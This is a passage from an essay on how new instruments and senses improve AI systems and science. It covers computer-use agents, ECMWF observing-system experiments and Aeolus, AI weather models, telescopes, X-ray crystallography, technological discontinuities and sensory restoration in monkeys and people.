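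Better vision must account for part of the rise on the original benchmark, at least for agents that use only screenshots. These agents have to read small labels and find a button's exact position before they can click it. But over the same period, developers also introduced reasoning models and trained them on computer tasks.

Researchers could separate these causes by testing older and newer models with both formats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model completes 10% of the tasks using the tree and 5% using screenshots, while a newer one completes 55% and 65%. The 45-point gain with the tree can't come from better vision, because neither model was given an image. The gain with screenshots is 60 points, and the extra 15 would be a rough estimate of how much came from better vision or more practice with screenshots. *OS-Omni* allows this kind of test because it can run an agent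 with the tree, with screenshots or with both.

Weak statistical evidence suggests that skill as an agent and skill at vision can develop separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that, after accounting for general capability, models that were better at tasks that require acting over many steps tended to be worse at vision and perhaps at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and it may not hold for agents that depend on a screen, because many agent tasks take place in text.

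Even if most of the rise came from reasoning and training, the screenshots may have been necessary for it, as sensors are for feedback in Silver and Sutton's argument. An agent that clicks the wrong button can see the error message and try something else. It could improve a great deal at office work this way without getting better at seeing, but it could not have practised without some view of the screen.

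## What new instruments add to AI systems in science and robotics

When a company adds image or sound input to a commercial model, it usually makes many other changes at the same time, so the new input's contribution is hard to isolate. Weather forecasters can measure an instrument's contribution more cleanly by rerunning months of past forecasts without it and checking how much worse the results become. Forecasting centres developed this method for physics-based systems, and researchers now run similar tests on AI models that learn from instrument readings.

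### Rerunning the weather without one instrument

A forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A forecasting centre makes the analysis by correcting its own forecast from a few hours earlier with new readings from balloons, aircraft, ground stations and satellites. A computer model then calculates how the weather will develop from there. In an observing system experiment, researchers repeat this process for past dates without one kind of reading, then compare the results with those of the full system.

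Bormann, Lawrence and Farnan (2019), in *Global observing system experiments in the ECMWF assimilation system*, left out five kinds of data in turn. They worked with the system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and covered eight months between 2016 and 2018. Their main measure was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5 kilometres up, which describes large weather systems well. Three days ahead, the errors outside the tropics rose as follows:

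| Data left out | Share of all observations | Rise in error, Southern Hemisphere | Rise in error, Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave readings from satellites | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| Infrared readings from satellites | 57% | 2–3% | Less than 6% |
| Balloons, aircraft, ground stations and buoys | About 10% | 2–3% | 10% |

The infrared instruments supplied more than half of the observations but mattered much less than the microwave ones. Clouds block infrared radiation, so forecasters used their readings mainly in clear skies. The infrared instruments also flew on only four satellites, while microwave readings of humidity came from eleven and covered most latitudes at least every two and a half hours.

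When the researchers left out the microwave and infrared data together, the forecasts got worse by more than the sum of the losses from leaving out each one alone. When only one was missing, the other had made up for some of the loss. The combined loss is probably overstated, because the researchers didn't retune the system to work with so little data. Still, the result means that leaving out one instrument at a time can understate what overlapping instruments contribute together.

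Adding inputs one by one has a different problem, which is that each input's apparent value depends on the order. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) gives an example from an AI model that estimates the weather between ground stations. If the model first receives the difference in elevation between the stations and the target location, a later input that also describes the terrain may seem less useful.

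The result also depends on what researchers treat as the truth. Bormann and colleagues tested 12-hour forecasts of high-altitude winds over the Northern Hemisphere, made without data from balloons, aircraft and ground stations. These forecasts were 8% worse than forecasts made with the full data when checked against balloon readings, and over 40% worse when checked against ECMWF's regular analyses. But when the researchers checked each set of forecasts against its own later analyses, the forecasts made with less data seemed 12% better. Where there are no readings, nothing corrects a mistaken forecast, so the next analysis repeats the mistake and the forecast appears to have been right. From about three or four days ahead, the comparisons agree much better.

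### From one microwave sounder to seven

A microwave sounder measures the microwave radiation that air gives off, at frequencies sensitive to temperature or moisture at different heights. Duncan and Bormann (2020), in *On the Addition of Microwave Sounders and NWP Skill*, removed all the sounders from ECMWF's system and then put back one, three, five and seven pairs of temperature and humidity sounders. They ran each version for three and a half months of 2018.

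The first sounder brought the largest improvement. It reduced the mismatch between short-range forecasts and some other instruments' readings by 1% to 2%, while all seven together reduced it by 3% or more in places. The later sounders each helped less, but even the sixth and seventh, which flew in orbits much like those of earlier ones, improved the forecasts. This is what one would expect from more data of an existing kind.

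Duncan and Bormann then tested a new instrument, the humidity sounder on the Chinese satellite FY-3D, by adding it to the complete system. In the Southern Hemisphere, it cut errors in forecasts two to four days ahead by up to 1%. Elsewhere the effect was close to zero. The satellite was launched in November 2017, but ECMWF had no live feed of its data until summer 2019 and started using the sounder in its daily forecasts that December. In 2020 the centre still wasn't using the temperature sounder on the same satellite, because its readings had errors that varied with scan angle and that the usual corrections couldn't remove.

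Older microwave instruments have also become more valuable without being modified. Their humidity readings were of limited use at first because clouds and rain disturbed them. Forecasters then learned to calculate how clouds affect the signal, so they could use readings they had previously thrown away. Greater use of these readings is one of the main reasons for recent improvements in forecasts, though the number of instruments has also grown. This supports the view that existing inputs can contain a lot of unused information.

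### A satellite that measures wind

Aeolus, the first satellite to measure wind with a laser, gave weather forecasters a new kind of measurement, whereas another microwave sounder would have given them more of a kind they already had. The European Space Agency selected the mission in 1998, launched it in 2018 and operated it until 2023. The satellite sent pulses of ultraviolet light into the atmosphere and measured the small change in frequency of the light that came back from air molecules, clouds and dust, which shows how fast the air is moving along the beam.

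Before Aeolus, forecasters had direct wind readings from balloons and aircraft, but few from the tropics or the southern oceans. They could also infer wind from other satellites by tracking clouds and moisture across successive images. Aeolus could therefore fill a gap in direct readings, but forecasters could already infer some of what it measured.

Several teams have run forecasts with and without it:

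- In Rennie, Healy and colleagues, *Aeolus positive impact on forecasts with the second reprocessed dataset*, ECMWF researchers report that the satellite's best data reduced errors by 0.5% to 2% up to three or four days ahead.
- Borne, Knippertz and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of Aeolus observations on wind and rainfall predictions*, used the same forecasting system over more than three years. Wind errors fell by about 0.5%, and by up to 1.5% in the upper part of the tropical weather layer.
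- Martin (2023), in *Impact of assimilating Aeolus observations in the global model ICON*, found reductions of 2% to 4% on global average when comparing forecasts of up to five days with a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. Compared with direct readings, the short-range gains were only 0.1% to 0.6% in the Northern Hemisphere and up to 1.6% elsewhere.
- Chou, Kushner and Mariani tested Canada's forecasting system in the Arctic, where wind and temperature errors fell by 0.7% to 0.9%.

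ECMWF had a stake in the result because its staff helped develop the processing of Aeolus data before and after the mission was chosen. This makes the tests with other forecasting systems useful, and they also show a benefit.

The improvement was largest about 15 kilometres above the tropical eastern Pacific, where forecasting centres disagree most about the wind. Rennie and colleagues explain that wind is harder to infer from temperature readings in the tropics than elsewhere, so forecasters have fewer ways to estimate it there. Borne and colleagues found that forecasts of rainfall also improved, though Aeolus didn't measure it. The largest gains, for heavy rain five to ten days ahead, reached several percent on a score that compares the areas of forecast and observed rain. Better wind data may have helped the system place storms correctly.

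### Noise and delay

Aeolus might have helped more if its readings had been less noisy. Its signal was about half as strong as planned even at its best. In clear air, a single wind reading typically had an error of 4 to 8 metres per second, while ECMWF's own short-range forecast of the same wind had an error of about 2. A reading that is less accurate than the forecast can still improve it. If the two errors are independent, the best combination of them has an error of:

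σ = 1 / √(1/σ_f² + 1/σ_r²)

Here σ_f is the error of the forecast and σ_r is the error of the reading. With a forecast error of 2, a reading with an error of 4 reduces the combined error by 11%, to 1.79. A reading with an error of 8 reduces it by 3%, to 1.94. Four independent readings with an error of 8 reduce the combined error as much as one with an error of 4. These figures apply to a single place and moment, and the effect on forecasts of the whole atmosphere is smaller.

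The noise got worse with time. By mid-2022, the signal was 30% of its July 2019 peak, probably because contamination on the optics blocked some of the laser light. Around 15 kilometres up in the tropics, the short-range benefit in late 2021 and 2022 was roughly a third of what it had been with the best early data. Engineers had revised the processing 15 times by late 2022. Better processing recovered part of the value of older measurements, but it couldn't restore the lost signal.

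Aeolus also took a long time to become useful. Twenty years passed between its selection and its launch, and another 16 months passed before forecasters could use its data every day. Faster AI researchers might shorten the work on data processing, but they would have more trouble shortening the construction and testing of a satellite.

Global weather forecasts gain about one day of useful range per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, according to a common rule of thumb. Bormann (2021) equates a 1% change in error at day five with about one hour of forecast skill. In the Northern Hemisphere, Aeolus improved forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height by about 0.5% to 1% up to four days ahead. That is roughly half an hour to an hour of skill, or two and a half to five months of ordinary progress, which is useful for one instrument but not much of a discontinuity. All the microwave instruments together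 added six to seven hours at day three in the Southern Hemisphere, or about two and a half to three years of progress, but this gain wasn't a single jump either, because forecasters brought the instruments into use over several decades.

### AI forecasts from raw observations

Most leading AI weather models were trained on analyses, especially ERA5, which combines many decades of observations with the output of a physical model. Analyses already contain much of the information from satellites, so giving an AI model the raw satellite readings as well partly repeats that information in another form. The readings add new information to the extent that they are more recent than the analysis or contain details that it lost.

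In September 2026, Google researchers tried this with a new global model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). Forecasting centres produce a global analysis only every six hours and need several more hours to publish it. At two in the afternoon, for example, the latest analysis may describe the weather at six in the morning, while the latest satellite pictures are from one o'clock. WeatherNext 3 receives both, so it can start a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues report that this improves forecasts for the first hours, especially of rain and other conditions that change quickly.

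This result comes from Google, the model's developer. The new model's overall lead over its predecessor is also weak evidence of what the satellite pictures alone contributed, because Google also made the network wider and deeper, increased the resolution, used analyses going back to 1959 instead of 1979 and trained the model on readings from thousands of ground stations.

Adding ground stations strongly biased the model's predictions in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas, where stations are rare, though they are common in Europe and North America. To fix this, the researchers invented 2,000 stations an hour at random locations and filled in their temperatures from existing analyses. The model then gave more sensible estimates in remote places and did no worse at real stations it had never trained on. The station data worked properly only after the researchers had mixed it with information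 they already had.

Other AI models avoid analyses altogether. GraphDOP, from ECMWF, learns only from instrument readings and predicts future readings. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, estimated what each reading contributes to its forecasts without having to rerun them. For reading i, their estimate amounts to:

impact = (y_i − ŷ_i) × s_i

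Here y_i is the actual reading, ŷ_i is the reading the model predicted, and s_i is how much the forecast error changes per unit change in the reading. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees warmer than predicted and each extra degree lowers the forecast error by 0.3 units, the impact is −0.6, meaning that the reading lowered the error by 0.6 units.

Most kinds of readings improved the forecasts, but two microwave sounder frequencies made them worse on average. Both respond to a mixture of the ground and the air above it, which may be hard for the model to separate. Near the South Pole, balloons contributed slightly more than satellites to one-day temperature forecasts. Satellites contributed much more to four-day forecasts, presumably because the weather arriving by then is still over the ocean, where there are few balloons.

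These estimates show how a reading affects a forecast when all the other readings are present, not how well a model trained without the instrument would do. Laloyaux and colleagues used a reduced version of GraphDOP and had not yet tried withholding instruments from it.

### Taking an input away from an AI model

Researchers have done the more direct test on some AI models. One of the clearest results comes from a system that predicts clouds over the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a telescope in Chile. Astronomers want to know how much starlight will get through in the next half hour so that they can point the telescope at a clear part of the sky. The system uses images from a camera at the site and from a weather satellite.

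*Multi-modal transmission forecasting for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (2026) reports that the AI model's forecast error 20 minutes ahead was 32% higher without the satellite data. The model then did about as well as simple methods that assume the clouds will stay put or drift without changing, and at 30 minutes it did slightly worse. This is because a camera on the ground shows only the clouds overhead, and better analysis of its pictures can't reveal a cloud that is still beyond the horizon.

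The same kind of satellite picture had almost the opposite effect on Global MetNet, an AI model that predicts rain around the world. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) reports that removing the pictures lowered the model's critical success index by 0.03 to 0.05 for current rain, more than removing any other input, but made little difference for later hours. This index is the number of correct rain forecasts divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

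The two results are consistent because an instrument's value depends heavily on the other inputs a model receives. The observatory's own camera shows the present state of the sky, so its model needs the satellite to predict what is coming. Global MetNet does not have a camera at every point on Earth, so satellite pictures are its best source on current weather.

Some instruments are nearly redundant. *DAWP* (2025) describes an AI model that predicts the future readings of several satellite instruments. Even without past readings from a particular infrared sounder or humidity sounder, it could predict that instrument's future readings fairly well from the others. Developers can also decide in advance to use fewer instruments. The model in *HealDA* (2026) uses satellite radiation readings only from microwave sounders, which work well in cloudy conditions, cover the globe and produce less data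 than the most detailed infrared instruments.

Another disadvantage of a new instrument is that it has no past data for training AI models. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) could train the forecasting part of its system on 37 years of ERA5 data, but modern satellite instruments have much shorter records. To fill some of the gaps, the paper used ERA5 and the laws of physics to simulate observations from June 2018 to June 2022 for two microwave sounders and a set of satellites that measure how the atmosphere bends GPS signals.

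The calculated readings contain no new information about the weather in those years, because they come from an analysis the developers already had. But the model learns from this translation how such readings relate to the state of the atmosphere, which helps it learn more from the extension, the real readings.

### New predictions from old instruments

An existing instrument can sometimes do a job it wasn't built for. GOES-East is a weather satellite that takes frequent pictures of the Americas. *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (2026) uses an AI model to estimate carbon dioxide from these pictures, weather data and information about the land surface. It compares the estimates with measurements from OCO-2, a satellite built to measure carbon dioxide, and from TCCON, a network of ground instruments.

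The scores below are values of R², where 1 would mean that the estimates account for all the variation in the measurements and 0 would mean that they account for none of it:

| Inputs | Compared with OCO-2 | Compared with TCCON |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Without the two frequencies most sensitive to carbon dioxide | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Without any data from GOES-East | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Removing GOES-East hurts the model's performance more than removing any other input, so the researchers call it the main source of information. But on the OCO-2 comparison, the model did nearly as well without GOES-East, apparently because it could estimate much of the variation from the weather and the land. The comparison with ground instruments is better evidence that GOES-East adds information, since the score there falls by more than a third without it.

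Doctors have recorded electrocardiograms for over a century, mainly to study heart rhythm and signs of damage. The model by Selivanov and colleagues, described earlier, also detected thickened heart walls from them. This gain came from better processing of an old signal and required no new instrument.

But training this ability still required other instruments, because the right answers came from patients' scans. Similarly, nobody could have checked the carbon dioxide estimates without instruments that measure carbon dioxide directly. New instruments can therefore add to what AI systems do even when the finished system doesn't use them, by providing the right answers to train or check a system that uses an older, cheaper instrument.

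### Touch, lidar and measurements of cells

Overlap between inputs is also a problem for robots and cars. A camera can show a robot where a cup is, but the robot's hand often hides the cup as its fingers close. Pressure sensors in the fingertips can then detect the cup starting to slip. For a block in plain view, the camera may already provide everything the robot needs.

Tests of touch sensors should report results for each task separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot succeeds in 70% of its attempts at each of ten tasks. Touch sensors raise this to 95% on the two tasks where the hand hides the object and change nothing on the others. The average rises from 70% to 75%, which makes a large gain on two tasks look like a small gain on all ten.

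Engineers can test a robot's use of touch by disconnecting the sensor after the robot has learned to use it, or by training a second robot without the sensor from the start. Disconnecting it shows how much the first robot relies on touch, but that robot may fail at tasks it could have learned to do without the sensor. Training a second robot is the better measure of what touch adds, because that robot might learn to hold objects differently or look at them from another side.

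How much lidar appears to help a car can depend on the test conditions. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses, while software has to estimate distance from camera images. In daylight, good software may do this well enough that lidar adds little. At night, the camera receives much less light, but lidar supplies its own. Tests done mostly in daytime would therefore tend to understate what lidar contributes to safety.

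In biology, one measurement can often partly predict another. For example, a model of living cells might receive the amounts of various proteins as well as data on which genes are active. These measurements overlap because cells use active genes to make proteins. But cells also alter proteins and break them down, which gene activity doesn't fully reveal. Finding out how much the protein data helps with a particular question, such as how a cell will respond to a drug, requires comparing models with and without that data.

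### Laboratories that choose their own measurements

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and instruments measure the result, which the software uses to choose the next experiment. Silver and Sutton consider this combination of new readings and the ability to act on them the most promising source of progress. The laboratory's equipment partly determines how fast the software can learn.

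A hypothetical laboratory searching for a better battery material has ten furnaces, and each sample needs ten hours of heating, so it can make 24 samples a day. If the software already chooses a sample in a few seconds, making it a hundred times faster will hardly shorten the search. Choosing better samples helps much more. If the software finds a good material after 120 samples instead of 480, the search takes 5 days instead of 20.

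Noisy measurements can cancel that gain. If one measurement has an error of σ, the average of n independent measurements has an error of σ/√n, so halving the error takes four measurements of each sample. If the laboratory's instrument can make only 24 measurements a day, the 120 samples again take 20 days at four measurements each.

More money can solve part of this problem. A second instrument would halve the time spent on measuring, and a hundred furnaces could heat a hundred samples in ten hours. But extra equipment helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten such experiments would still take a hundred hours of heating, however many furnaces the laboratory bought.

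## What new instruments and new senses did before AI

Scientists were adding new kinds of measurements to their work centuries before anyone built an automated laboratory. Doctors have since given animals and people new senses or restored lost ones, and evolution has produced new senses over more than 500 million years. For each case, we can ask how soon the new input became useful, if it did, and whether it helped with anything beyond what it measured.

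### Tools and scientific revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that science changes when scientists replace one set of concepts with another. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought Kuhn had generalised from a single case, quantum mechanics. In *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, Dyson argued that new tools start revolutions more often than new concepts do. He counted six concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years besides quantum mechanics, including Darwin's and Einstein's, and about twenty tool-driven ones. His main examples of tool-driven revolutions were those started by the telescope and by the use of X-rays to find the structure of large molecules.

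The historian Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1980s that the craft of making instruments often advances before theory does, and that scientists who get a new technique try it on everything they can. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, is more cautious. His *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of particle detectors, treats instruments, experiments and theories as separate traditions that change at different times, so none of them always leads. Galison also linked Einstein's theory of relativity to tools. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves magnetism and machine grease* recounts that the theory depended on thought experiments about clocks. But the clocks gave Einstein a problem to think about and no new measurements, so they are poor evidence for the value of a new input.

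Dyson's count depends on what he was willing to call a revolution. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics, has tried to count more systematically. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries. These are all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences up to 2022, and 228 more from seven books that list a hundred great scientists or discoveries. He reports that every one required a "sophisticated" method or instrument.

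The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Krauss's definition includes mathematics and statistics. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes counts, although Penrose made no observations. Statistical methods appear in 62% of the discoveries. Krauss also has no list of failed projects to compare with the successes, so his data can't show whether new instruments improved the odds of success. If 90 out of 100 successful projects used a new instrument and 90 out of 100 failed projects did too, the instrument made no difference.

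In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) counts 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or tools in their own right. He also picks out ten tools that contributed to many later prizes. Grouping them by what they do (the grouping is not his) shows that only some of them resemble a new sense:

| What the tool mainly does | Tools and dates |
|---|---|
| Gives a new kind of reading | X-ray diffraction (1912), electron microscope (1933), NMR spectrometer (1946) |
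| Separates substances | Centrifuge (1924), electrophoresis (1930), partition chromatography (1941) |
| Produces beams | Particle accelerator (1929), maser, the forerunner of the laser (1954) |
| Copies DNA | PCR (1985) |
| Processes data | Modern statistics (1925) |

The NMR spectrometer measures the magnetic behaviour of atomic nuclei. Statistics is closer to a translation than to a new sense, since it helps people use data they already have.

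*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) gives better evidence that instruments spread beyond the field that produced them. Physicists built the first NMR spectrometer, and chemists, biologists and doctors now use the technique. The paper traces more than 350 fields to a new method or tool, and reports that microscopes, spectrometers and X-ray devices each made over ten fields possible. About a quarter of the 350 fields study the tool itself, as laser physics does, and could hardly have started without it. Researchers in the other fields still use each instrument for the same kind of question. An electron microscope shows very small structures, whether in a virus or in a piece of steel, and it has wide effects because researchers in so many fields have questions about small structures.

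The gap between a new tool and the discovery it leads to may also have become shorter. According to *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a summary of another of Krauss's papers by the careers website AcademicJobs, the gap averaged 30 years in the 1800s, while 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years. Part of this change could be due to new tools coming out more often, even if scientists are no quicker at using them. If a new microscope comes out every 40 years, a discovery made at a random moment will come an average of 20 years after the latest model, but if one comes out every four years, the average gap is two years.

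### The telescope

A closer look at single instruments shows where the time went.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1608 | Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applies for a patent on a telescope |
| 1609 | Galileo builds his own and studies the Moon |
| January 1610 | Galileo finds moons circling Jupiter |
| Late 1610 | Galileo sees that Venus has phases like the Moon's |
| 1687 | Isaac Newton publishes his theory of gravity |
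| 1729 | James Bradley reports a yearly shift in the positions of stars, caused by the Earth's motion |
| 1838 | Friedrich Bessel measures the distance to a star from its apparent movement as the Earth circles the Sun |

Galileo's first findings took less than two years, and one of them ruled out the ancient system. In that system, Venus always stayed roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never look nearly full, but Galileo saw that it sometimes did. His observations also fitted Tycho Brahe's system, however, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The first direct evidence that the Earth moves came from Bradley, 120 years after Galileo's first telescope.

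Johannes Kepler made one of the major advances of the period without a telescope. In 1609 he published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse, worked out from Tycho's naked-eye measurements. His best model with a circular orbit disagreed with those measurements by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon, and he trusted Tycho's accuracy enough to give up the circle. This supports the view that existing kinds of input already contain enough information for major advances, though Tycho's instruments were also much more precise than those of earlier astronomers.

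Newton used Kepler's laws together with telescopic measurements of the moons of Jupiter. His theory covered falling bodies and tides as well as planets, so within about eighty years the telescope had helped change physics far outside astronomy. By then the telescope was one of several contributions, along with Kepler's work, pendulum experiments and new mathematics.

### X-ray crystallography

In a crystal, atoms lie in regular layers. When X-rays strike it, those that reflect from a deeper layer travel further than those that reflect from the layer above. The two sets of waves reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths. Lawrence Bragg expressed this in 1912 as:

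nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. If X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres give their first strong reflection (n = 1) from table salt at 15.9 degrees, then d is 0.154 / (2 × sin 15.9°), or 0.28 nanometres. That distance is too small for any light microscope to show.

| Date | Event |
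|---|---|
| 1895 | Wilhelm Röntgen discovers X-rays |
| 1912 | Max von Laue and his colleagues photograph the pattern that X-rays make after passing through a crystal |
| 1913 | William and Lawrence Bragg work out the structures of table salt and diamond |
| 1934 | J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot photograph the pattern from a protein crystal |
| 1953 | James Watson and Francis Crick propose the double helix for DNA, using Rosalind Franklin's X-ray results |
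| 1958 | John Kendrew's team publishes the first structure of a protein, myoglobin |

Learning to interpret the results took longer than building the instrument. According to Krauss, von Laue's group needed only an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate, and inventors developed six of Krauss's ten leading tools for under $1,000 each in 2025 prices. A photograph of the pattern records the strength of each reflection but not its phase, which is how the crests of the waves line up, and researchers need both to calculate a structure. The Braggs could guess the arrangement of atoms in salt and check it, but guessing was hopeless for a protein of more than a thousand atoms.

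Max Perutz found a way around this in the 1950s by attaching heavy atoms, such as mercury, to a protein and comparing the patterns with and without them. Electronic computers then did the arithmetic. Bernal and Crowfoot's photograph had shown in 1934 that protein crystals give detailed patterns, but turning such patterns into a structure took 24 years, extra measurements and much better processing.

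X-ray crystallography is one of the best examples of an input that had effects far beyond its original subject. Von Laue wanted to know whether X-rays were waves. Forty years later, his method changed genetics by helping to reveal the structure of DNA, which immediately suggested how cells could copy their genes. But Watson and Crick also relied on chemical measurements of DNA and on building models by hand, and biologists worked out the genetic code in the 1960s mainly with biochemical experiments.

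### How often technologies jump

Two successful instruments can't show how common such successes are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) provides a broader record, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to the temperature at which superconductors work. It measures jumps in years of earlier progress, the unit introduced at the start.

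| | At least 10 years of progress | At least 100 years | At least 100 years, and a clear break from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last column. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them as an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun, the intercontinental missile and a new type of superconductor.

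None of the ten is an instrument for observing the world, but few of the survey's 38 trends involve such instruments. They don't include the smallest object a microscope can show or the faintest star a telescope can detect. The closest is the energy of particle accelerators, which physicists use to study matter, and it never jumped by even ten years' progress. AI Impacts also leaves out measures that start from zero, where new instruments often have their most obvious effect. For example, the number of known moons around other planets went from zero to four in January 1610.

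The share of trends with a large, clear jump (12 out of 38, or 32%) is also too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately favoured trends that seemed likely to contain one. They collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished (AI Impacts, 2019). Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them had gone through a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

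Sempere includes radar, which is certainly a new sense, among his discontinuities. Radar detects ships and aircraft in darkness and cloud by their radio echoes, and he notes that German submarines became much less effective after their enemies deployed it. However, he mostly relied on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. A critic in the discussion also replied that almost anything looks gradual to someone who examines enough variables.

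Radar did have effects outside warfare. Charles Townes and Edward Purcell both worked on it during the Second World War. Townes then helped to create the maser, and Purcell the NMR spectrometer, using the skills with microwaves and radio equipment they had gained from radar work. Radar's readings of the positions of submarines and aircraft had no use in chemistry.

The survey also gives some evidence on whether progress speeds up after a jump. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a jump. With the new superconductor of 1987, for instance, the annual rise in the record temperature went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, such as the great pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

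Jumps were also much more common on narrow measures. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The jump made by the first Atlantic telegraph was narrow too. The telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for texts longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month.

### Monkeys with a third colour

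Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone, the eye cells that distinguish colours, so they can't tell red from green as most people can. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso, Jay and Maureen Neitz and their colleagues injected a virus carrying a human pigment gene into the retinas of adult males. The gene made some of their cones sensitive to redder light, which in effect gave them a third type.

The researchers had trained two of the monkeys to find a patch of colour among grey dots on a screen and touch it for a reward. For about 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys still failed on the colours they had always missed. They began to succeed at about the time the pigment reached high levels, and they kept the ability for more than two years of testing. The delay was mainly the time the cells took to make the pigment. The adult brains seem to have used the new signal almost as soon as it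 was strong enough.

The monkeys' new colour vision is probably the clearest case of a rapid gain from an added sense. The new signal reached the brain in a format it already handled, through cells and nerves that had compared colours all the monkeys' lives. The researchers suggested that the signal had split an existing pathway for blue and yellow into two, so the brain may have needed little or no rewiring. Nobody knows whether the monkeys experience new colours or only notice new differences. The experiment measured colour vision and gives no reason to think the monkeys improved at anything else.

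### Sight after years of blindness

People who gain sight after years without it have much more to learn. Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded, arranges operations for children in India who have been blind from birth or early infancy, often because of cataracts. In 2011 Richard Held, Sinha and their colleagues reported tests done within two days of surgery on five patients aged 8 to 17. Each patient felt or looked at a toy block, then had to pick it out from a pair of blocks. The patients scored 98% using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the first block and had to recognise it by sight, they scored 58%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

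The patients could therefore tell the shapes apart by sight almost immediately, but they couldn't connect what they saw with what they knew from touch. They learned to do this quickly with experience, and those who took the test again had improved greatly, in one case after only five days. Some visual abilities needed no practice. In 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues found that nine newly sighted children fell for two well-known illusions about the length of lines within two days of surgery.

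Learning to separate objects took longer. Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) studied three people who had gained useful sight late. When they looked at overlapping shapes, they tended to treat every patch of colour as a separate object, but if a shape moved, they could see at once which parts belonged together. When the researchers tested them again 10 to 18 months after treatment, they had become much better at still pictures.

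Some abilities may never fully develop. Patients treated late usually don't get normal sharpness of vision, and even a short early gap in vision can have lasting effects. In 2001, Richard Le Grand and colleagues reported on 14 people who had cataracts removed at two to six months of age. At least nine years after treatment, these patients were still worse than others at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth.

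### Hearing through 22 electrodes

A cochlear implant replaces the damaged part of the inner ear with a microphone, a processor and up to 22 electrodes, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly. A healthy ear has about 3,500 of the cells that do this job. What people gain depends heavily on what they had learned before:

| User | First days | Following months | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
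| Adult who lost hearing after learning to talk | Hears sounds, though speech often seems robotic | Usually learns to follow speech in quiet places | Hears melodies normally |
| Adult deaf from birth | Notices sounds | Learns to recognise some everyday sounds | Follows speech without lip-reading |
| Child deaf from birth, with an early implant | Notices sounds | Starts to learn spoken language, which takes years | Hears pitch as precisely as other children |

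For an adult who used to hear, the implant provides a poor version of a signal the brain has already learned to use. This is similar to late fusion, where the language model already has most of the knowledge it needs. An adult deaf from birth gets the same signal but can do much less with it.

Children can gain much more if the implant comes early enough. In 2010 John Niparko and colleagues reported on 188 deaf children they had followed for three years after the operation. Those who got an implant before 18 months learned spoken language faster than those who got one later. The effects go beyond hearing, since a child can use language to learn about almost anything.

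But deaf children who grow up with sign language also develop a full language, entirely through sight. So the broad gain comes from access to language, and hearing is only one way to get it. A language model already has that access before it is given a camera.

### Eyes and the Cambrian explosion

Over evolutionary time, a new sense can change the bodies and brains of the animals that use it. During the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago, most of the main animal groups appeared in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years. In his book *In the Blink of an Eye* (2003), the zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that the evolution of eyes set it off. He argued that once predators could see their prey from a distance, prey had to evolve armour, camouflage or speed, and predators had to evolve better ways to catch them.

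Eyes could certainly have evolved quickly enough. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye like a fish's through 1,829 changes of 1% each. Together these multiply to a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. They assumed that selection changed a feature by only 0.005% per generation, so the number of generations was:

ln(80,000,000) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

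At one generation a year, an eye would take less than half a million years to evolve. The calculation doesn't include the evolution of the brain needed to use the eye.

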